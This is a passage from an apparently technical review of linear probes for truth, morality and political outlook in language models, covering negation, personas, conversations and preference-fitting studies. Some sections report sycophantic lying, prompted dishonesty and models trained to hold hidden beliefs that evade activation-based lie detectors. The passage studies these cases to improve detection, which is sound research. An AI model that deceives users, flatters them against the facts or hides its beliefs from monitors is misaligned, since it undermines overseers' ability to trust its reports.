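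Planted beliefs also provide a less certain ground truth than board games do. An Othello position follows from the rules, but fine-tuning a model on a claim doesn't guarantee that the model believes it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that researchers have to use much the same methods to check whether a planted belief took hold as they would to check for any other belief. If a probe and the model's behaviour disagree about a planted claim, researchers can't tell from the training documents which is right.

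Othello-GPT shows that predicting sequences can produce an organised representation of something that never appears in the data, and that a linear probe with the right labels can find it. An internal political map is therefore possible in principle. But all 20 million training games obeyed one set of rules, and each position had one correct description. Political texts come from people who disagree, and no rule determines which opinion must follow from another. Without such rules, researchers can't directly apply the compression test to politics, because it requires knowing when two histories lead to exactly the same state.

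To build an artificial case closer to politics, a researcher could invent a population whose opinions on 50 made-up issues all depend on two hidden traits, have each person write about a few of the issues, and train a small model on the texts. The researcher would then train a second model on texts by people whose opinions on different issues were independent. If a probing method found two organising dimensions in the first model and none in the second, researchers would have much better reason to trust it on a model whose outlook nobody designed.

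## Testing whether the structure stays the same across topics, personas and conversations

In Othello, a direction that means "mine" on move 10 should still mean "mine" on move 40, because the rules never change. Conversations have no such fixed rules, so a direction's meaning may change from one context to another. A researcher might find a clean left–right direction using short statements about taxes, then apply it to a long argument about abortion in which the model is playing a senator. If the scores look different there, the model may be representing a different view, or the direction may no longer measure what it did before. Lee and colleagues account for this problem by defining a linear representation only over a named set of inputs. A claim that a direction is stable should likewise list the contexts in which it was tested.

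Most of the evidence concerns truth rather than politics, because researchers can check a truth probe against known facts. Truth should also be an easy case, since "Paris is in France" is true whoever says it. If a truth direction changes meaning between contexts, there is at least as much reason to doubt that a left–right direction keeps its meaning.

### Truth probes and the word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that a truth probe could work on a new topic but fail on negated statements. They rebuilt a published probe, a small neural network, for Meta's model LLaMA 30b. After training on statements about six subjects, such as animals and cities, it correctly classified 83% of statements about a seventh, scientific facts. When they negated those statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun",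 accuracy fell to 41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific statements and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data raised it only to 53%.

Contrast-consistent search did no better. Its loss was close to zero, but its accuracy was only 50–57%. At the last layer, the probe assigned an average probability of 0.97 to statements without a negation and 0.04 to statements with one, so it had mostly learned to detect negation.

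Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that a probe might track instead of truth, and the most relevant one for personas is "believed by person X". A probe that measures what the current speaker believes will look like a truth probe as long as the speaker is a well-informed assistant.

*Truth is Universal*, a 2024 reply by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, proposed that models represent truth in a plane. One direction separates true from false statements whatever the wording, and another reverses its meaning when the statement contains "not". A classifier based on this idea sorted simple statements into true and false with 94% accuracy.

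Whether probes fail on sentences with "not" depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probed every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In their main model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, linear probes trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect on such sentences from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10, the probes had an AUC close to 0 on sentences like "The city of Paris is not in Australia", so they ranked nearly every false sentence above nearly every true one. In the middle layers, the probes did well on both kinds of sentence.

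An AUC near 0 means that the probe reliably detects something other than truth. Let m be 1 if the city and country belong together and −1 if they don't, and let n be 1 for a plain sentence and −1 for one with "not". A sentence is true when m × n = 1. A probe that detects only m gets every plain sentence right and every negated one wrong. Disc colour in Othello was likewise the product of a disc's owner and whose turn it was. The early layers may contain m and n before the model has combined them.

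The variance in the activations fits this explanation. At layer 7, the direction that reverses with "not" accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth, and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, which *Truth is Universal* analysed, they accounted for about 33% each, and the general direction dominated in later layers. The plane therefore seems to describe one stage of the model's processing.

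Results also depend on the task. Truth became decodable later for arithmetic than for simple facts. It became decodable about as late for statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five names. A probe trained on a two-city version reached an AUC of 0.57 on five cities, while one trained on five cities reached 0.82. The harder statements are also longer, so length may explain part of the gap.

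Poulis and colleagues found that even a neutral instruction changed the truth direction. They put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, the new direction was almost perpendicular to the one found without the instruction, and probes trained on the plain statements became much less accurate at some layers. Probes trained under differently worded instructions closely resembled each other, so the important change was from reading a statement to judging it. A researcher makes the same change by training a political probe on plain statements and then using it while the model answers a questionnaire.

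### Why failed transfers are hard to interpret

A probe might fail in a new setting because the model has no direction common to both settings, or because the training data wasn't varied enough for the probe to find one. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others.

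These probes failed on two kinds of lying, with an AUC of about 0.55. One was sycophantic lying, where the model abandoned its original answer to a science question because a user who claimed expertise preferred another. In the other, a prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, and Ying and colleagues counted true statements as lies because the user expected false ones. But a single probe trained on all the kinds of lying together did well on each.

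They conclude that directions of varying generality coexist in the model. A tax probe that fails on abortion would therefore not prove that the model lacks a general left–right direction. Success after joint training is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the joint probe may have combined several specific directions into one that fits all the labels. It can't have been measuring literal truth alone, since the label "lie" covered false statements in one setting and true ones in another.

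The angle between two directions is a poor guide to whether they will transfer. Ying and colleagues compared two probes' weights, a and b, with a version of cosine similarity that takes account of how the test activations vary:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. Suppose a = (1, 1) and b = (1, −1). They are perpendicular, so their ordinary cosine is 0. If the first entry of the activations has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated, cos_Σ is (100 − 1)/101 ≈ 0.98. The two probes give almost the same scores because they differ only in how they treat an entry that hardly varies.

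This measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test texts. It predicted AUC on new kinds of statement with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for ordinary cosine similarity. The 0.98 is not very surprising, since a probe whose scores match those of a good probe must also be good. The lower figure for cosine similarity is a reason for caution about studies that report only the angles between probes.

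*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* illustrates the same point when the model changes. The direction separating unsafe from safe requests rotated by 17–35° with further training, but the original probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the main test set. Rotation alone doesn't show that a probe has stopped working, so a stability test also has to measure the probe's performance.

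### Text that should make no difference

Some changes in a reading are correct. A model told that four children are playing in water should consider it more likely that the children are wet. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested whether truth probes respond to such premises and ignore irrelevant ones. They define the premise effect as

PE = p(claim after the relevant premise) − p(claim alone)

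and express the errors as multiples of it. For an unrelated premise, the error is the absolute value of

[p(claim after the unrelated premise) − p(claim alone)] / PE

If the probe gives "the children are wet" a probability of 0.50 on its own, 0.80 after the sentence about water and 0.62 after an unrelated sentence, the error is 0.12/0.30 = 0.4. An ideal probe would have an error of 0.

The probes for four models with 7 or 13 billion parameters generally responded to relevant premises, but unrelated premises and strings of random characters often changed their outputs too. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found that relevant context usually changed truth representations more than random context did. Some drift is therefore expected whenever the text before a statement changes, and a study of personas needs to measure that drift before attributing a shift to the persona.

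Probes can also fail on texts much longer than those they were trained on. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of when a model should join a group conversation, a probe trained on three-line summaries performed close to chance on complete conversations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that probes trained on short texts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks did not generalise to long texts.

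### Facts that flip during a conversation

Lampinen and colleagues tracked a truth direction over whole conversations with Google's Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes/no questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", and gave the model each question once with each answer. They recorded the residual stream at the answer token and trained a logistic regression to predict whether the answer was factual. Because of this pairing, the regression can't predict the label from the word "yes" alone.

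They summarised the results with a margin score:

margin = Σ_i [φ(q_i, a_i⁺) − φ(q_i, a_i⁻)]

where φ is the probe's score before its conversion to a probability, and a_i⁺ and a_i⁻ are the factual and non-factual answers to question q_i. If the probe gives "No" a score of 3 and "Yes" a score of −2 for the question about sound, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores later become −1 and 2, it adds −3. A margin near zero means that the probe no longer separates the answers, and a negative one means that it separates them the wrong way round.

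In the first test, the user announced that it was opposite day and asked for the opposite of every real answer. The model then gave two reversed answers, including that the Earth is larger than the Sun. The margin shrank sharply after the announcement and became negative after these answers. A direction for ethics also flipped. The probe might therefore have been measuring which answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one.

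To remove this possibility, Lampinen and colleagues added questions asked on opposite day to the training data and labelled the answers by the real facts. The retrained probe had to find a direction that separated true from false answers both with and without the game. They then tested it on two longer scripted conversations, which they inserted into Gemma's context as if Gemma had produced them. One was an excerpt from a published conversation about whether a language model is conscious. In the other, the model described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god.

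In both cases, the margin stayed positive for general facts but became negative for questions about the topic of conversation. By the end of the consciousness conversation, for example, the probe classified claims that the model has subjective experiences as factual and denials as non-factual. The reversal appeared in the first layers where the probe could reliably decode truth, about a third of the way through the layers or somewhat later, and persisted in later layers.

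Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way. The table shows how often they were correct.

| Questions | No earlier text | Opposite day | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The chakra questions give a clearer result than the questions about the model's consciousness, whose factual answers are open to dispute. Results also got worse on identity questions, such as whether the model is a large language model, after the conversation in which the model claimed to be a god. Questions that seem unrelated to a topic may therefore be closer to it than the researcher intended.

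Several variations suggest that the role the model plays matters more than whether the claims are present. When Gemma itself took part in the consciousness conversation, the result was much the same. In a scripted argument between two models, the margin swung back and forth depending on whose turn it was. When a final exchange was added to the chakra conversation in which the model criticised its earlier replies, the margin moved much of the way back.

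Fiction had a much weaker effect. The researchers replaced the conversation with a request for a story, followed by a long story in reply. A story about a civilisation inside the Sun barely moved the readings. One about a language model named Gemma becoming conscious moved them somewhat more, but still much less than the conversations did. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the stories also differ from the conversations in content and format. A better test would use the same sentences twice, once as a character's dialogue and once as the assistant's replies.

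The flips were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter one. Alibaba's Qwen3 14B reproduced the result for opposite day but answered the later questions too poorly for a useful test. Contrast-consistent search was less robust than logistic regression and, after a conversation, often did worse than chance even on general facts. Lampinen and colleagues also steered Gemma along a related direction trained on activations just before the answer. This steering pushed answers about chakras towards "yes" with no earlier text and towards "no" after the chakra conversation, but its effect on the consciousness questions stayed the same.

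These are only a few conversations, most of them scripts chosen to be dramatic. They show that a truth direction can flip, but not how often it does in ordinary use. *The Assistant Axis* found that models also drift away from the default persona in therapy-like and philosophical conversations, so those are a sensible place to look for flips.

### Political personas

A persona can change the relations between many concepts at once. Kozlowski and Boutyline built semantic axes from pairs of antonyms. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) extended this method by giving the model one of four system prompts: an empty prompt, "Respond as a helpful AI assistant", "Respond as an American liberal Democrat" or "Respond as an American conservative Republican". Under each prompt, they computed vectors for 9,493 common English words and 33 axes such as good–bad and soft–hard. They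 mainly used Llama 3.1 8B and took its activations from three-quarters of the way through its layers.

With no system prompt, a word's position on the liberal–conservative axis was unrelated to its position on the good–bad axis (r = .02). With the assistant prompt, "liberal" was weakly associated with "good" (r = .21). Words closer to "liberal" were also closer to "good" under the liberal persona (r = .75), as were words closer to "conservative" under the conservative persona (r = .79). The pattern was absent in the early layers and appeared by about halfway through the model.

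The axes also moved. The table shows the cosine similarity between the liberal end of the liberal–conservative axis and the positive end of each of five other axes. With no system prompt, all five similarities were between −.03 and .10.

| | Liberal persona | Conservative persona |
|---|---|---|
| Us (as opposed to them) | .52 | −.48 |
| Good | .39 | −.47 |
| Successful | .40 | −.45 |
| Strong | .37 | −.46 |
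| Wise | .39 | −.37 |

This table alone would be weak evidence of a worldview, since a model told to be a liberal could produce it just by treating "liberal" as a positive word. The other axes are more informative. "Collective" aligned with "good" at .29 under the liberal persona and was almost unrelated to it under the conservative one. "Hard" aligned with "conservative" at .39 under the conservative persona but only .08 under the liberal one. Masculinity was also weakly linked with strength under the conservative persona. The prompts mentioned none of these things, but political psychologists have found similar differences between American liberals and conservatives.

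Kozlowski and colleagues tested whether the changes were specific to one model by comparing eight models from four families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the conservative persona's cosines from the liberal persona's for all 528 pairs of axes. They compared these differences rather than the raw cosines because most of the geometry is the same under both personas, so the raw cosines would agree between models even if the personas had no consistent effect. The differences correlated at .84 on average between models.

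They also trained separate word vectors on 69 million tokens each of liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails. The differences between the two sets correlated at .64 on average with the differences between the personas. The persona prompt therefore seems to elicit associations that the models learned from partisan writing. Repeating both calculations without the 32 pairs that involve the liberal–conservative axis would be a useful check, because that axis changed by far the most.

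The new geometry also partly predicted the model's behaviour. Steering along one axis, such as soft–hard, shifts the model's ratings of words on other axes, such as good–bad. Under each political persona, the cosines between axes measured under that persona predicted these side effects best (r = .59 for the liberal and .74 for the conservative), and those measured under the opposite persona predicted them worst (.44 and .57).

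The researchers then tested fixed probes for truth and morality. They trained the probes without a system prompt on uncontroversial material: 9,192 true and false statements based on Wikipedia articles, and 8,000 acceptable and unacceptable actions, such as calling in sick honestly or dishonestly. On new examples of the same kind, the truth probes were 94–99% accurate and the morality probes about 99%. Accuracy stayed high under both political personas, except that a truth probe built from sparse autoencoder features fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative persona.

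On controversial statements, the same probes' outputs changed with the persona's politics. For truth claims that liberals usually endorse, the linear probe's median probability of "true" was 86% with no system prompt and 98% under the liberal persona, but well below 50% under the conservative persona. For controversial actions that conservatives usually endorse, the three morality probes gave medians of 3–21% under the liberal persona and 67–97% under the conservative one. Among the exceptions was the linear truth probe in Gemma 3 4B, which moved significantly in the direction opposite to the expected one on claims that conservatives endorse.

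On a standard validation set, the probes would have looked accurate under every persona, because standard sets contain only statements that everyone agrees on. The probes' readings changed on disputed statements, which are the ones that matter for a worldview.

The readings without a persona don't establish that Llama is liberal either. The probes classified most liberal stances as true or acceptable, in line with the model's answers. But some of the truth claims, such as those on climate change, have a factual answer, so a probe that measured only truth would also appear to lean liberal. The moral items avoid this problem, but a probe trained on uncontroversial actions might still be responding to how acceptable an action sounds in most of Llama's training text.

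### Three explanations for a changed reading

When a fixed probe gives a different reading in a new context, one explanation is that the model still represents the concept, such as truth, but along a different direction that the probe misses. A second is that the probe was always measuring something else that coincided with the concept in the training data. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), for example, describes the "truth" that models encode as consistency with the majority of their training examples. A third explanation is that the model is representing a character's view, and the probe reads that view correctly.

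The second and third explanations can both be right. A probe that measures what the current speaker accepts never measured truth, and its output will correctly track the views of whichever character is speaking. The model may also have come to treat the false claim as true.

If the truth direction had rotated for everything, probes should have become less accurate on general facts as well as disputed ones. Their accuracy on general facts mostly held up, both in the conversations Lampinen and colleagues tested and with the personas Kozlowski and colleagues used. The swings during the scripted argument fit the third explanation best, because only the speaker changed while the topic stayed the same. Lampinen and colleagues favour a similar view, that the representations change with the role the model is playing.

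Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, offer some indirect support. They had Llama 3.2 3B play honest and deceptive characters, such as a whistleblower and a spin doctor, and computed the principal components of its activations. Probes that used only the first three components transferred better between most pairs of deception datasets than probes on the full activations, as we would expect if the datasets have the kind of character in common. However, they may also have transferred better because a probe with three inputs is much less able to overfit than one with thousands.

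Sturgeon and colleagues found a result that seems to conflict with the political one. When Llama 3.3 70B played historical figures, false claims the figures believed scored higher on the truth probe than false claims they would have rejected, but not high enough to look true. The two studies tested different kinds of claims. The training text contains many statements that light does not travel through an ether, for example, but it contains both sides of most political disputes. A persona may have more influence on topics where the training text contains conflicting claims.

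Sturgeon and colleagues read activations at the end of the statement, while Kozlowski and colleagues read them at the last token before the model's reply, where information about the upcoming answer is likely to be strongest. When Kozlowski and colleagues instead averaged over all the tokens after the system prompt, the differences between the personas' axes kept the same pattern (r = .95) but were about half as large. The differences therefore extend beyond the last token, but they may partly reflect the upcoming answer.

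### An experiment to separate them

The experiment has to vary truth and the character's opinion independently. Sturgeon and colleagues did this for Darwin and other historical figures, using true and false statements that each person would have accepted or rejected. The same design would work for the speakers in a conversation like the one about chakras. The researcher would collect all four kinds of statement for many characters and topics, then probe the model's activations on each statement with and without the character.

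The researcher would then compare the original truth probe, kept fixed, with two new probes trained on activations recorded while the model is in character. One predicts whether a statement is true, and the other predicts whether the character accepts it. Both new probes need testing on characters and topics that were not in their training data.

| Explanation | Fixed truth probe | New truth probe |
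|---|---|---|
| The concept moved | Fails on disputed statements, and on general facts too if the move is general | Recovers the truth along a different direction |
| The probe never measured truth | Fails even without a character, wherever truth and its stand-in disagree | Could succeed or fail |
| The model represents a character's view | Follows what the speaker accepts, and switches when the speaker does | Succeeds if the model also keeps track of the truth |
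| The model now treats the claim as true | Keeps the new reading after the character is gone | Fails on the disputed statements |

The new truth probe is the main thing missing from the conversation study. Training it on general facts alone would not be enough, because the old probe already classifies those correctly after the conversation. The training data must also include other disputes in which a character's opinion differs from the truth.

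The choice between fixed and retrained probes can change the conclusion. When Sturgeon and colleagues trained a character into Llama, their most intensive method raised the truth scores of the character's false beliefs on both kinds of probe. It also lowered the scores of modern truths that the character would have rejected, but only on the retrained probes.

They also report that the direction for the character's acceptance was almost perpendicular to the truth direction, with a cosine of −0.003. This is weak evidence that the two are separate, because perpendicular probes can still give similar scores. Comparing the two probes' scores on all four kinds of statement would be a better test.

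It would also help to run the experiment on a model whose beliefs are already known. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs and confirmed those beliefs from the models' written reasoning and their behaviour on new tasks. Every activation-based lie detector tested did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. A probe that passes the four-way test with prompted characters could therefore still fail on beliefs that come from training.

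Political opinions need a different version, because most of them are neither true nor false. The researcher can still separate what follows the character from what stays with the statement. Let s_ip be a probe's score for statement i when the model plays character p, and let e_ip be 1 if the character would endorse the statement and −1 if not. Then

s_ip = α_i + β e_ip + γ_p + error

where α_i stays with the statement across characters, β measures how strongly the score follows the character's opinion, and γ_p is a general shift that the character causes in all scores. The γ values are set to average zero.

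Suppose that an approval probe gives these scores:

| | Playing a socialist | Playing a libertarian |
|---|---|---|
| "Taxes should rise" | 3 | −1 |
| "Taxes should fall" | −2 | 2 |

Here β is 2, γ is zero for both characters, and α is 1 for the first statement and 0 for the second. Most of the reading comes from the character, with a small remainder in favour of higher taxes. Only that remainder could be the model's own opinion, but it could also come from the wording of the statement or from how often the training text endorses it. Testing paraphrases would help show whether the wording is responsible, and comparing the remainder with the views expressed in the training text would help show whether the training text is.

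### How to run a stability test

The contexts should include changes that ought to alter the reading as well as changes that ought not to. For a left–right probe trained on short statements, a reasonable set would be:

| What to vary | Example | What a stable probe should do |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Train on taxation, test on policing | Separate left from right on both |
| Wording | Paraphrases, statements with "not" | Ignore the paraphrase, follow the change in meaning |
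| Instruction | A plain statement, then "Do you agree?" | Keep the same order of statements |
| Irrelevant text | A recipe of the same length as the persona prompt | Barely move |
| Persona | None, assistant, liberal, conservative, a non-political character | Depends on whose view the probe is meant to measure |
| Conversation | After 0, 1, 5 and 20 turns, on and off the topic | Change only if the view it measures changes |
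| Framing | The same sentences as fiction and as the model's own replies | Show whether the role or the content causes a shift |

Researchers should decide before the test whether the probe is meant to measure the politics of the text, of the character the model is playing, or of the model itself. A probe of the character should give a reading that changes with the persona, but the same change means that a probe of the model's own outlook has failed.

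The main test must use the same probe weights, constant, layer, token position, cut-off and test statements in every context, and any rescaling of the activations must also stay the same. Retraining the probe in a new context doesn't test whether the original probe still works there, so those results should be reported separately. The choice of layer is especially important. In Llama 3.3 70B, the truth probe that Sturgeon and colleagues had trained on plain text reached an AUC of 0.92 at layer 56 when the statements appeared in chat format, but was no better than chance at layers 24–30.

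Before looking at disputed statements, the researcher should test the probe in each context on statements whose labels nobody disputes. If the probe fails on those, its readings on the disputed ones mean little. If it succeeds, the researcher should still report results on the disputed statements separately, because overall accuracy can hide errors on them. If 5% of the test items are disputed, a probe that gets all of those wrong and 95% of the rest right still has an overall accuracy of about 90%.

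For each context and each kind of statement, the report should give the AUC and the margin as a share of its original value. A share of 1 means no change, 0 means the separation has disappeared, and a negative value means it has reversed. In the example about sound in space, the margin went from 5 to −3, so the share is −0.6. The raw scores are also useful, because a persona can raise or lower all of them without changing their order. The shift caused by irrelevant text is a baseline for judging the shifts in other contexts.

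The uncertainty depends mainly on how many topics, personas and conversations the test includes. Testing two hundred statements after one conversation still gives a sample of only one conversation. Kozlowski and colleagues handled the similar problem with topics by swapping the persona labels for all the statements on a topic together when they calculated significance. A researcher with ten conversations should likewise treat each conversation as one unit. A probe that works in nine conversations and reverses in the tenth is not stable, so the researcher should report the worst result alongside the average.

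## Comparing internal readings with what the model says and chooses

Suppose a probe passes a stability test and places a model firmly on the left, but the model recommends left-wing and right-wing policies equally often. The probe is then probably tracking something other than the model's own politics, so a claim about a model's worldview needs evidence from its behaviour as well as its activations.

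A probe and the model's answers may agree because one outlook shapes both. They may also agree because both follow a persona or the slant of the prompt, or because a probe at the last token before the reply only detects the answer the model is about to give. Agreement is more informative if the probe reads the tokens of a statement that comes before the question, and if its scores predict which individual statements the model will endorse.

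Disagreement also has several explanations. If the answers follow a clear pattern that the probe misses, the labels may not match the model's own categories, as with black and white in Othello. If the probe separates left from right but the answers don't, the model may not use the information, may use it in reverse, or may have learned in post-training to answer political questions differently. The model could also be hiding its opinion, but a gap between probe and answers alone doesn't establish that. If the answers change with every rewording of the question, there is no fixed behaviour to compare with the probe, so researchers need to measure how stable the answers are first.

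### Fitting a scale to choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The models had to reply "A" or "B". Each pair appeared in both orders, so a model that always replied "A" would be scored as indifferent.

They then gave each outcome a utility, a number for how much the model favours it. Choices vary between prompts, so the method treats each utility as a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

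P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. An algorithm searches for the means and variances that best match the observed choices.

Suppose a model compares three policies, a higher minimum wage, new railways and a lower fuel tax. Each has a variance of 0.5, so the denominator is 1. The model chooses the minimum wage over the railways 69% of the time, and the railways over the fuel tax 69% of the time. Utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 fit both results, because Φ(0.5) = 0.69. They also predict that the model will choose the minimum wage over the fuel tax 84% of the time, because Φ(1) = 0.84. If it does, one scale describes all its choices. If it instead chooses the fuel tax over the minimum wage 69% of the time, its preferences form a cycle. With these variances, the best fit gives all three policies the same utility and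 predicts 50% for every pair.

Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models grow. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of options produced a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The fitted utilities also predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. Linear probes could also predict the utilities from activations.

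A consistent scale doesn't show where the preferences come from. It might reflect how favourably people write about each outcome in the training text. The utilities of larger models resembled each other more, which Mazeika and colleagues tentatively attribute to overlapping training data. A model's choices can also conflict with its stated opinions. On the fitted scale, GPT-4o valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States, but it may deny having such preferences if someone asks directly. Someone who attributes a worldview to GPT-4o has to decide whether to rely on its choices or its stated opinions.

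### Making one option better by degrees

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is too easy, and that real values should extend predictably to new cases. They took 100 statements from the same list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each. For example, successive versions of a statement about religious freedom might give believers better legal protection. People reviewed the versions, and another model checked their order.

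Each tested model then chose between every version and each of 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair. A model with coherent values should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. On average across 16 model set-ups, only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences met this standard, with a range of 10.1% to 80.1%. When the models chose between two versions of the same statement, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. They could evidently rank the versions, but their choices often departed from that ranking when the alternative was an unrelated statement.

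Coherence didn't rise steadily with model size. The table shows the share of sequences without a reversal for each model in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, from smallest to largest.

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Letting the model reason before answering helped throughout this family, but it lowered the score of GLM-4.5 from 79.5% to 70.7%.

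A sequence fails the test for even a small reversal, such as the model choosing one version in 10 of 20 trials and the next in 9. But a completely flat sequence passes, and the top scorer, Opus 4.6 with reasoning, had notably flat results. The models do better on less strict measures. Curves without any reversals fitted the results closely (average R² of 0.93), and a version's place in its sequence helped predict held-out choices. The models mostly respond in the right direction, with many small reversals.

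These results are compatible with the low rate of cycles in the earlier study, because two outcomes drawn at random from a list of 500 usually differ a lot, while neighbouring versions of one statement differ only slightly. Reversals were most common on personal freedom and religion, subjects that divide people politically, where about 40% of sequences passed. For statements about life and species, 68% passed without reasoning and 89% with it.

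### Political questionnaires

*Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) gave eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models the Political Compass, an online test that uses 62 propositions to place people on an economic and a social axis, each running from −10 to 10. For each model, the study sampled 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer format, option order and other details, whereas many earlier studies had used a single prompt.

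If the test is run carelessly, it can assign a political position to a model whose answers don't depend on the questions. A model that always picks the first option, "Strongly Disagree", scores 4.36 towards the authoritarian end of the social axis. Averaging over four arrangements of the options removes this effect, but it also puts a model at the centre if it guesses at random or goes only by the position or letter of each option. A model that agrees with everything can still end up away from the centre. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, scored near the centre, but exactly half of its answers pointed towards the libertarian left, as chance would predict, so its score reflected a lack of signal rather than a moderate opinion. In the largest Gemma model, with 27 billion parameters, the share was about 70%.

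That 70% could describe a stable outlook, since someone who is broadly on the libertarian left may still disagree with that side on three propositions in ten. If the outlook is stable, the exceptions should be the same propositions under every prompt, but the average can't show whether they are.

Changing the language typically moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points, but rarely changed the relative positions of the personas. Having the model write out an answer before choosing an option also shifted the scores. The score also combines the direction of an answer with its intensity. When the 27-billion-parameter Gemma played a centrist, it appeared to move toward the centre on the economic axis mostly because it expressed similar opinions more mildly. The share of "strong" answers fell from 61% to 21%, while the share of left-leaning answers fell only from 71% to 64%.

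### Moral judgments and hidden choices

Some reports of incoherence rest on weaker evidence. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) wrote four moral dilemmas and framed each in three ways for each of three ethical theories. They gave the resulting 36 prompts to three fairly small models, used Gemini to help translate the 108 answers into formal logic, and looked for contradictions between answers to the same dilemma under the same theory.

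Their headline figure, a contradiction rate of up to 78%, comes from one dilemma about lying to a mother with dementia, framed in terms of duties. It represents seven of nine pairs of answers. Across all four dilemmas, 9 of 36 pairs conflicted under duty ethics and 7 of 36 under utilitarianism. (The paper gives the utilitarian average as 22%, but its individual figures come to 19%.)

The prompts also differ in more than wording. One about the mother stresses a universal duty to tell the truth, while another stresses the duty to protect a vulnerable person. Someone might answer these differently without changing their principles. In the printed example, one answer makes the right choice depend on motives and consequences, and the other makes it depend on weighing honesty against harm. Nokhiz and colleagues count these answers as inconsistent, but most readers would probably find them compatible.

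Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, used a clearer test. A model secretly picked one of ten numbers or named things and answered yes/no questions from another model trying to guess it. After every turn, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the copy which item it had picked. (The "probing" in the title refers to this question, not to a classifier on activations.)

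Nearly every game contained at least one change of item. When the items were numbers, GPT-4o named a different one on 43% of turns, although its answers to the guesser never contradicted each other. The rate was 23% when the items were named things. The other models' rates ranged from 11% to 100%. Fine-tuning one model to keep its probabilities for the ten items constant reduced its rate from 37% to 14%, but 95% of its games still contained a change.

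GPT-4o's result shows that a model can answer consistently without a fixed hidden choice, because several items may fit everything said so far. Unless the game's text contains the chosen item, the model has to keep it in the activations of earlier tokens and retrieve it when needed. A political outlook differs from an arbitrary choice made at the start of a conversation because training can store it in the model's parameters, which are the same at every turn. The game is therefore better evidence about goals that a model sets itself during a conversation than about attitudes it already has from training.

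### Beliefs that predict decisions

Smolin and Wilder found much more stability when they inferred one hidden number per case from a model's answers. Besides kidney screening, their cases covered Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify a secret enemy, and predictions of which condition in a social-science experiment would score higher. They inferred the number from the model's answers to questions about probability and used it to predict the model's decisions, then did the reverse. Using two hidden numbers per case did not detectably improve the results.

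They also presented the same decision in different ways. For someone who maximises expected gains, acting when a probability exceeds one third is equivalent to treating a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or to accepting a bet at 2:1. Weaker models often required a higher probability when the decision was framed as a bet. The strongest model they tested this way, GPT-5.6 Terra, largely lacked these effects. For the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

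The beliefs still depended on the reasoning the model wrote before stating them. In the two models tested for this, differences in that reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in stated probabilities for the same case.

These findings don't contradict the reversals on religion and personal freedom. Each case contained relevant evidence and had a yes-or-no answer, while a choice between two values has neither. The method also infers a separate number for every case, so a model could pass the test with 500 unrelated beliefs. Showing a worldview in the same way would require a few hidden traits that predict the model's opinions on many different issues.

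### What a probe can read and the answers do not reflect

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared probes with answers in six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. Each model judged whether German texts were by people or by AI. To put probes and answers on one scale, Laubrock used

d′ = √2 × z(AUC)

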